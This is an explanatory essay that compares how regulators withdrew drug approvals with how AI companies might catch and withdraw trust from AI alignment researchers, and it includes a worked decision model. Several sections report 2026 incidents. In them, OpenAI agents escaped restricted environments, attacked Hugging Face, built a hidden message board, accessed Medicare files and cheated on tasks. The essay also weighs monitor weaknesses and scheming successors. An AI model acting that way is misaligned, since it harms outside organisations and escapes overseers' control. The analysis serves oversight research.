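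Reports of side effects had the same weakness. The FDA found 109 cases of serious heart problems in people who had taken hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine for COVID-19, 25 of whom died. But 92 of the 109 were also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the FDA could not calculate a rate because it didn't know how many people had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. A randomised trial with fewer than 5,000 patients answered a question that 2.4 million courses of treatment had left open.

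The enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine also made it harder to study alternatives. In April 2020 *Nature* reported that some patients were turning down trials of other treatments because they wanted hydroxychloroquine. President Trump had been praising the drug before the FDA acted, so the authorization was not the only cause. The FDA said joining a trial was the best option, and it authorized the drug only for patients who could not join one.

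False evidence of harm interrupted research too. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study, supposedly of hospital records from around the world, that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate. Within days, the WHO suspended the part of its own trial that tested the drug. The WHO resumed it in early June, and the paper was retracted soon afterwards because its data could not be verified. A monitoring system that reacted to every alarming report would sometimes stop useful work unnecessarily.

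### Convalescent plasma

The expanded access programme for convalescent plasma had no control group, so researchers compared patients who received plasma early with those who received it late. Among roughly the first 35,000 patients, 8.7 per cent of those treated within three days of diagnosis died within a week, compared with 11.9 per cent of those treated later. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were when treatment began.

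The FDA authorized plasma in August 2020 partly because of such comparisons. The RECOVERY trial then randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24 per cent of each group died within 28 days. Its investigators stopped enrolling patients for this comparison in January 2021. In February the FDA limited the authorization to plasma with a high level of antibodies, given early in a hospital stay, and in December it narrowed the authorization to patients with weakened immune systems.

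However, a later American trial of about 1,200 outpatients found that early treatment with antibody-rich plasma roughly halved the chance of going to hospital.

### How often accelerated approvals hold up

Accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that probably predicts a benefit to patients. The FDA introduced this route in 1992, after pressure from AIDS activists, and usually requires the sponsor to gather confirmatory evidence after approval.

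Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals of this kind, granted between 2013 and 2017, for more than five years:

| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still waiting for a decision | 7 | 15% |

Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. At least nine approvals became regular without this evidence, usually because the drug had improved another surrogate measure. Some of those drugs may still help patients, but regular approval doesn't show that they do.

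Sponsors are also often late in completing confirmatory trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a failed drug can stay in use. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. The confirmatory trial had trouble recruiting American women because they could get the drug without risking a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of its 1,708 participants were from the United States. The results, announced in March 2019, showed no benefit. Among women who received the drug, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who received the placebo.

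FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing. The hearing took place two years later, and the agency ended the approval in April 2023. The drug had been available for twelve years, including four after the trial failed. The drug's defenders argued that it might still help women at higher risk than most of those in the trial. That was possible, but the approval would have lasted indefinitely if the FDA had waited for proof that no group benefited.

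In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Sponsors must now report on the trial's progress about every six months, and a quicker withdrawal procedure replaces the kind of hearing that delayed the decision on Makena.

The FDA used accelerated approval again in August 2026, for Moderna's influenza vaccine mFLUSIVA. It had refused to review the application in February, but changed its mind eight days later when Moderna proposed different approval routes for different age groups, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna’s mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision* (2026). Consultant360 (2026) reports that a trial of 40,805 adults supported full approval for people aged 50 to 64. For people aged 65 and over, the FDA relied on immune responses in a trial of 2,992 adults.

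In its approval letter, FDA (2026) requires Moderna to compare the vaccine with a high-dose influenza vaccine in people aged 65 and over. The study was due to begin on 31 August 2026, 26 days after approval, and to finish in July 2029, with a final report by 31 May 2030. Older people could therefore receive the vaccine for four winters before the final report, although Moderna must send interim results from the end of 2027. The FDA may withdraw the approval if the study fails to confirm a benefit or if Moderna doesn't pursue it diligently. These terms are much firmer than Makena's. The risk is also modest, because older people have other influenza vaccines and researchers know a lot about how antibodies protect against the disease.

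### A harm that withdrawal could not undo

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. More than 800,000 children had received at least one dose by November 2017. Its manufacturer, Sanofi, then announced that people who had never had dengue before vaccination could become more severely ill if they later caught it. The government suspended the programme within days.

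A second dengue infection is often more severe than the first. For a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection resembles a second one. A child who has already had dengue is past this danger, and for them the vaccine is protective. Over five years, Sanofi's trials found the following rates of severe dengue among participants aged 9 to 16:

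| Before vaccination | Severe dengue with the vaccine | Severe dengue without it |
|---|---|---|
| Had already had dengue | 0.08% | 0.48% |
| Had never had dengue | 0.40% | 0.17% |

Suppose these rates applied to 830,000 vaccinated children, 85 per cent of whom had already had dengue. The vaccine would prevent about 2,800 severe cases and cause about 290, a net benefit, but the roughly 125,000 children who had not had dengue would be at higher risk for years. The suspension protected only children who had not yet been vaccinated, because the government could not reverse the vaccine's effect on the immune system.

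The government could not undo the loss of trust either. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2018, after months of frightening and sometimes inaccurate publicity.

Sanofi found the problem by going back to stored blood samples. Its trials had taken blood before vaccination from only a minority of participants, so nobody knew which of the others had already had dengue. Scientists later tested samples taken about a year after participants joined, using a new antibody test that could distinguish past infection from vaccination. The test came too late to help the children who had already been vaccinated.

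### How long OpenAI took to trace its agents' attack

AI companies also have to discover harm after it has begun. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when some of them escaped their restricted environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack.

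Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own, two days after detecting it.

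The trouble had started much earlier, on 12 May, when an agent used a shared software service to leave a note for other agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the service gradually became their message board. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using it and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July. The May observation was like a voluntary report of a drug side effect that never reached the people deciding whether to continue.

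In June OpenAI's agents also gained access to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which OpenAI learned only in August. The delays in medicine and AI overlap:

| Case | First use or event | When the problem became clear | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Early March 2021 | 13 April 2021 | About 6 weeks |
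| Access to Medicare files | June 2026 | August 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| Agents' message board | 12 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 28 March 2020 | 5 June 2020 | About 10 weeks |
| Dengvaxia in the Philippines | April 2016 | November 2017 | About 19 months |
| Makena | February 2011 | March 2019 | About 8 years |

OpenAI's delays would matter more if research moved faster. At the hundredfold speed-up that advocates of early deference hope for, nine days would equal about two and a half years of ordinary research, and ten weeks would equal about 19 years.

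The agents were also fairly easy to trace once someone looked. They attacked a company that could complain, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorized. OpenAI says they were mainly trying to cheat on very difficult tasks. A scheming AI with a long-term goal would have more reason to avoid leaving such evidence.

Since the attack, OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. If an alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing costs of the activity it covers. This could make a repeat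 of the July attack much shorter. But the monitors look for acts such as unauthorized access and data theft, and an AI can produce a wrong research result without doing either.

### Pauses at OpenAI and what followed

OpenAI has stopped work several times because it was worried about its models. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI later wrote that some research had continued during the pause and that some work had resumed under stricter conditions. Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays.

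OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

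Outside checks were less reassuring. In October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

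In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

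These decisions are evidence that a leading developer can stop, even while competing for customers and investors. OpenAI acted far faster than the FDA did with Makena, because it owned the systems and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. But OpenAI itself also decided when to stop, whether its fixes were good enough and when to start again. The Johnson & Johnson pause lasted about as long as OpenAI's September pause, but outside advisers considered the evidence in public before the Johnson & Johnson pause ended.

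The pauses also came while people could still manage without the models for a while. After deference, an AI would be doing the company's safety research, and people might be unable to continue that work if the AI were stopped. If the AI worked at a hundred times the ordinary speed, the company would lose about four years of ordinary research in a two-week pause, so the pressure to explain away a warning would be much stronger.

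### Why withdrawal might fail after deference

Someone has to notice the harm before an authorization can be withdrawn. A bad vaccine makes particular people ill, and a hacked company can see that someone has broken in, but subtly wrong alignment research has no patient or victim to report it. If an AI designed a test for hidden goals that missed one kind of scheming, models that schemed in that way would pass the test and then behave well, so the company might count the results as a success.

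The company would also lack a comparison group. The RECOVERY trial compared patients given hydroxychloroquine with similar patients who did not receive it. A company that had deferred to one AI would not know what an honest AI would have recommended. It could give the same research questions to separately developed systems and study where they disagreed, but systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes, and scheming systems might deliberately give the same answers.

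Errors would also spread into later work. Suppose that 1 per cent of an AI's results are wrong and that each new result depends on k earlier ones. The chance that it depends on at least one wrong result is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If k is 50, this is about 39 per cent, and if k is 200, about 87 per cent. Some errors would not matter, and others would become obvious when later work failed. But someone who found a serious error after several months might have to recheck much of the research, whereas the FDA could revoke the authorization for hydroxychloroquine without re-examining other drugs.

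Successor systems make this worse. If an AI passes a hidden goal on to a model it helps train, switching off the first AI doesn't remove the goal from the second, much as ending the Dengvaxia programme didn't undo the vaccinations children had already received. The company could delete the successor too, if it knew which models were affected and still controlled them. But by then a scheming successor might have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people that the warning was false.

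People may also lose the ability to check AI's work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to spot growths. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Researchers who stopped reading AI-written work could get out of practice, and they would also miss the new concepts that later work relied on.

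AI might take over monitoring at the same time as alignment research. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. AI monitoring may be unavoidable, because people can't read the activity of thousands of agents as it happens. But if the monitor and the researcher came from the same training process, a fault in that process could affect both.

### Keeping records for better systems to examine

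Defenders of early deference can answer that the decision need not be final if the company keeps good records. It could save every experiment, message and training run, along with copies of the models. Later systems, vetted with better tests, could then re-examine work that nobody could check at the time, so people would not have to recover the lost years of research themselves.

This has been done before. Sanofi learned who was at risk from Dengvaxia by running a new test on stored blood samples. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI improved its monitors and ran them on stored records, including the agents' written reasoning. It found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. The Straits Times reports that a broad review of past activity has led OpenAI to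 notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

Records would be most useful against honest mistakes. If the company had noted which results each model relied on, it could go back to the last model made before a serious error and repeat only the affected work. Records might also discourage sabotage, because an AI that expected a better examiner to read its work later would have a reason to behave, provided it also expected the company to be able to punish it or change its goals.

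For this to work against a scheming AI, the records would have to be complete, and the AI would have to be unable to alter them. The weakness that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, which suggests that such records are difficult to keep. The company could store copies on systems that people maintain, where its research AI can add entries but not alter existing ones.

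The later examiner would also have to be trustworthy for reasons that don't depend on the work under review. A successor that the first AI trained and tested would be a poor choice. A model from another developer, or one descended from a copy the company set aside before deferring, might be better. The company would have to fund that separate line of development during a race, when it would be tempted to spend everything on its fastest system.

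Even a perfect re-examination has to finish in time to prevent the harm. Re-examining the Dengvaxia samples produced the right answer, but only after more than 800,000 children had been vaccinated. If a scheming AI needed six months to prepare a takeover and a better examiner became available after three, the company could use the records to stop it, but after nine months the takeover might have left no one to use them.

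## A worked decision on an AI alignment researcher

Suppose an AI company leads its rivals by six months, and its newest AI has passed every test for hidden goals that the company can run. The company has to decide whether to defer to this AI on alignment research. All the inputs are illustrative, so the results show how the decision depends on them, not what any real company should do.

| Input | Illustrative value |
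|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is scheming, before any tests | 10% |
| Share of schemers that the tests catch | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the company defers to a schemer | 80% |
| Chance of catastrophe from outside while the company waits | 1% or 2% a month |
| Length of the outside danger | 6 months |
| Share of the outside danger that deference removes | 50% |

### The emergency and the alternatives

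The company believes there is an emergency because a careless rival, or someone misusing AI, could cause a catastrophe before its lead runs out. It puts the chance at either 1 or 2 per cent a month and can't tell which is right. Over six months the two figures come to:

1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

The company has asked its rivals and its government for a joint pause, and they have not agreed. If the company paused alone, the outside danger would remain. Its main alternative is therefore to wait, keeping people in charge of checking the research and accepting the slower pace. It could also test the AI for longer, or hand over only part of the work.

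The calculation covers only six months and assumes that later dangers are the same whatever the company does. It therefore favors waiting if an honest AI's work would go on protecting people for years, since it omits those later benefits, but favors deferring to the AI if a schemer might wait more than six months to cause harm.

### Deferring at once

Among 1,000 such AIs, half of the 100 schemers would pass along with all 900 honest ones, so an AI that has passed has a 50 in 950 chance of scheming, or 5.3 per cent. The risk of deferring to it is:

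5.3% × 80% = 4.2%

Deference would add 4.2 percentage points of risk and remove half of the outside danger. If that danger is 1 per cent a month, deference would remove only 2.9 points, so the company should refuse. If it is 2 per cent a month, deference would remove 5.7 points, for a net reduction of 1.5 points, so the company should approve. The break-even point is about 1.5 per cent a month.

This arithmetic simplifies the real decision. It treats all catastrophes as equally bad and leaves out side benefits, such as good advice from an honest AI. It assumes that honest AIs always pass the tests and never cause a catastrophe by mistake. It also credits a schemer with reducing the outside danger as much as an honest AI would, and it counts the same world as lost twice if both catastrophes happen. Correcting these last two simplifications changes the net gains by less than 0.2 points and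 doesn't change any of the conclusions so far.

### Two more months of testing

The company could spend two of its six months developing better tests. Suppose the old and new tests together would catch 80 of the original 100 schemers. Then 20 of the 920 AIs that pass every test, or 2.2 per cent, would be schemers, and the risk of deferring would fall to 1.7 per cent.

The delay also has costs. A catastrophe could happen during the two months, and deference would have only four months left in which to reduce the outside danger. At 2 per cent a month, the steps are:

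- The chance of getting through the two months is 0.98² = 96.0%.
- The chance that an AI that passed the old tests also passes the new ones is 920 ÷ 950 = 96.8%.
- The outside danger in the last four months is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%, and deference removes half of it, or 3.9%.
- The net gain is 0.960 × 0.968 × (3.9% − 1.7%), or about 2.0 percentage points.

That is better than the 1.5 points from deferring at once. The delay gives up about 2.1 points of protection against outside dangers but cuts the risk from the company's own AI by about 2.6 points.

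At 1 per cent a month, the same steps give 0.980 × 0.968 × (1.97% − 1.74%), or about 0.2 percentage points. The company should have refused to defer under the old tests, but under the new ones deferring is very slightly better than waiting.

If the outside danger is below about 0.9 per cent a month, the company should keep waiting, even with the better tests. Between 0.9 and 2.5 per cent, it should test for two months and then defer to the AI if it passes. Above 2.5 per cent, it should defer to the AI at once, because the danger during two months of testing outweighs the benefit of the tests.

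All of this assumes that the tests improve. At 2 per cent a month, the two rounds together must catch at least 74 per cent of schemers for the delay to be better than deferring at once. If the new tests caught no schemers that the old ones had missed, the AI would still carry a 4.2 per cent risk, but deference after the delay would remove only 3.9 points of outside danger, so the company should no longer defer at all. The company therefore needs some reason to expect better tests before it chooses to delay.

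False alarms would reduce the gain from testing first. If honest AIs failed the new tests one time in ten, the gain would fall from 2.0 to 1.6 points at 2 per cent a month, and almost to zero at 1 per cent.

### A restricted authorization

The company could also defer to the AI on some tasks and keep human checks on others, such as the design of successor systems. Suppose this lowers a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 80 to 20 per cent, but removes only a quarter of the outside danger instead of half. The risk of deferring is then 5.3% × 20%, or about 1.1 per cent. Deferring reduces the outside danger by 1.5 percentage points if that danger is 1 per cent a month, and by 2.9 points if it is 2 per cent a month.

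The company could also start with the restricted authorization, develop the new tests during the first two months, and defer fully to the AI if it passes. In this case, the assumed chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe during those two months is a third of 20 per cent.

| Choice | Net gain at 1% a month | At 2% a month | At 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer fully at once | −1.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 |
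| Test for two months, then defer fully | +0.2 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Restricted deference for six months | +0.4 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Restricted deference while testing, then full | +0.4 | +2.6 | +4.8 |

The gains are in percentage points. Restricted deference beats full deference when it removes more danger than it gives up in protection. With these inputs, this holds when the outside danger is below about 2.2 per cent a month.

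Restriction does well in the table because it cuts the harm by three-quarters and the benefit by only half. In practice the ratio could easily be worse, because the tasks that are easiest to confine are also those where deference saves the least time. If restriction halved the benefit but lowered a schemer's chance of causing catastrophe only from 80 to 48 per cent, the net gain at 2 per cent a month would be 0.3 points. To beat full deference, restriction would have to lower that chance to below about 26 per cent.

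### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring could lower the 80 per cent chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe. At 1 per cent a month, the company should refuse full deference unless that chance falls below about 56 per cent, which would require monitoring to stop roughly three in ten of the schemers that would otherwise succeed. Monitoring is more likely to achieve this if it is done by people or separately trained systems.

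Before starting, the company should write down when it will withdraw the AI's authorization. For example, the authorization could end at once if the AI tampers with a record or hides an action, and otherwise lapse after 30 days unless someone renews it.

Renewal differs somewhat from the first approval. If a schemer would do most of its damage in the first few weeks, most of the risk has passed by the time the company considers renewal, and stopping then brings less benefit than refusing the first approval would have. So the company could easily keep renewing an authorization that it should never have granted.

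### The inputs that reverse the answer

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone, for the choice between deferring fully at once and waiting.

| Input | Assumed | Approval at 2% a month becomes a refusal | Refusal at 1% a month becomes an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of scheming before any tests | 10% | Above 13% | Below 7% |
| Schemers that the tests catch | 50% | Below 31% | Above 66% |
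| Chance that a trusted schemer causes a catastrophe | 80% | At no value | Below 56% |
| Outside danger that deference removes | 50% | Below 37% | Above 72% |
| Length of the outside danger | 6 months | Under 4.4 months | Over 8.8 months |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. A careful person could defend a prior of 5 or 20 per cent as easily as one of 10 per cent.

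The evidence is slightly better on the share of schemers that tests catch. Audits by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded about 22 to 87 per cent of the time, a range that includes both reversal points for this input. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that test results mean much outside the settings researchers tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. An AI workforce doing alignment research would be such a group.

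These two inputs alone can change the risk of deferring about 24-fold. The risk is about 0.5 per cent with a prior of 5 per cent and tests that catch 87 per cent of schemers, and about 13 per cent with a prior of 20 per cent and tests that catch 22 per cent.

The outside danger and the share of it that deference removes are guesses too. The length of the lead is easier to estimate, because the lab can look at rivals' products, but a rival's unreleased models could be months ahead of the ones it sells.

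If a company is unsure about an input but thinks 1 and 2 per cent a month are equally likely, it can average the gains under the two values. Deferring at once then gains only 0.1 points, while testing first and restricted deference each gain about 1.1. The two cautious options do well because neither is much worse than the best choice in either case, whereas deferring at once loses 1.3 points if the danger turns out to be small.

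### Comparison with published guesses

The advocates' figures fit the example in one respect. They tentatively estimated a better than 90 per cent chance of success, given a good start and a lead of about a month. In the example, an honest AI halves the outside danger, so it succeeds about 94 per cent of the time if that danger would otherwise be 2 per cent a month, and 97 per cent if it would be 1 per cent.

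But the example leaves out some failures that the estimate allows for. An AI without hidden goals could still make a disastrous mistake, such as training a more capable successor too soon. If such an AI had more than a 1.6 per cent chance of doing this, the gain of 1.5 points at 2 per cent a month would disappear. An estimate of "above 90 per cent" is consistent with a chance several times that high.

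The estimate also assumes the good start, but the planners of a deliberate handover thought an AI takeover was arguably the most likely outcome. If the company therefore started from a 50 per cent chance of scheming, an AI that passed the same tests would still have a one in three chance of being a schemer, and the risk of deferring to it would be about 27 per cent. Deferring at once would then be better than waiting only if the outside danger were above about 12 per cent a month.

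### Who should judge

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the result depends a good deal on who chooses them. If the company in the example wanted to defer and thought the outside danger was 1 per cent a month, it could turn the refusal into an approval by lowering its prior from 10 to 7 per cent, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong.

Drug companies have similar incentives, but the FDA makes the final decision. A sponsor designs and pays for its own trials, so the FDA relies heavily on evidence from an interested party. But the agency can inspect the trial sites, and its reviewers often reanalyse the data on individual patients. Reviewers generally can't own shares in the companies they regulate.

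The FDA is not completely independent of the drug industry. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, which now cover most of the cost of reviewing medicines, and some reviewers later take jobs in the industry. But a company owes the fee for an application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient American agency.

An AI company would itself run the tests, choose the inputs and decide whether to defer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics of the industry liken letting AI companies write their own rules to letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance.

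### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with about as much access as employees have. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

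On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

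The choice of Accenture drew criticism because of its other business with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it could lose a valuable partner by publishing a damaging report.

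*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's own terms for assessors, set out on 22 September, covered four areas of work and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal when a finding could help an attacker. But anyone deciding whether to defer to an AI also needs to know what faults the assessor found before the company fixed them, because a fault that one assessor happened to notice suggests there may be others.

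Negotiations over publication were harder than the pledges had suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

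### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced the strongest arrangement so far. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that it excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

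Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

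METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside judge is useful in disagreements like this because a company assessing itself could look at the same evidence, place itself just below its own threshold and never have to explain why.

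But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is easier than trusting Anthropic but leaves less to check than the published reasons that accompany an FDA authorization.

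### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. Several of their tasks are directly relevant to the inputs of the worked example.

| Assessor | Main task | Closest input in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Chance of scheming, and the value of monitoring |
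| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Share of schemers caught |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Share of schemers caught |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Better tests |

None of them will examine the outside danger, which would require information about several companies, and none can stop OpenAI from deferring to its AI. They can only publish what they find, within limits.

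The limits are considerable. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That publication restriction matters a great deal for early deference because the AI doing the research may well be an internal model.

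Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff the assessors speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the restrictions largely matches thezvi's. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

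Employees may also be wary of speaking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dismissals could discourage the conversations that make embedded evaluation more useful than testing from outside.

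Courts could obtain some of what invited evaluators can't, because they can order a company to hand over documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit would probably last much longer than a six-month lead.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have trouble keeping up with the material. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An outside evaluator might therefore have to depend on AI analysis when judging whether a company can defer to AI early.

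Time is the other difficulty. A four-month assessment like Apollo's would use up two-thirds of the hypothetical company's lead if it began only when the company asked to defer. At 2 per cent a month, a perfect four-month test would gain only about 1.7 points, less than a two-month test that caught 80 per cent of schemers. Evaluators could answer much sooner if they had already spent months inside the company and had agreed with it beforehand on how to estimate the inputs.
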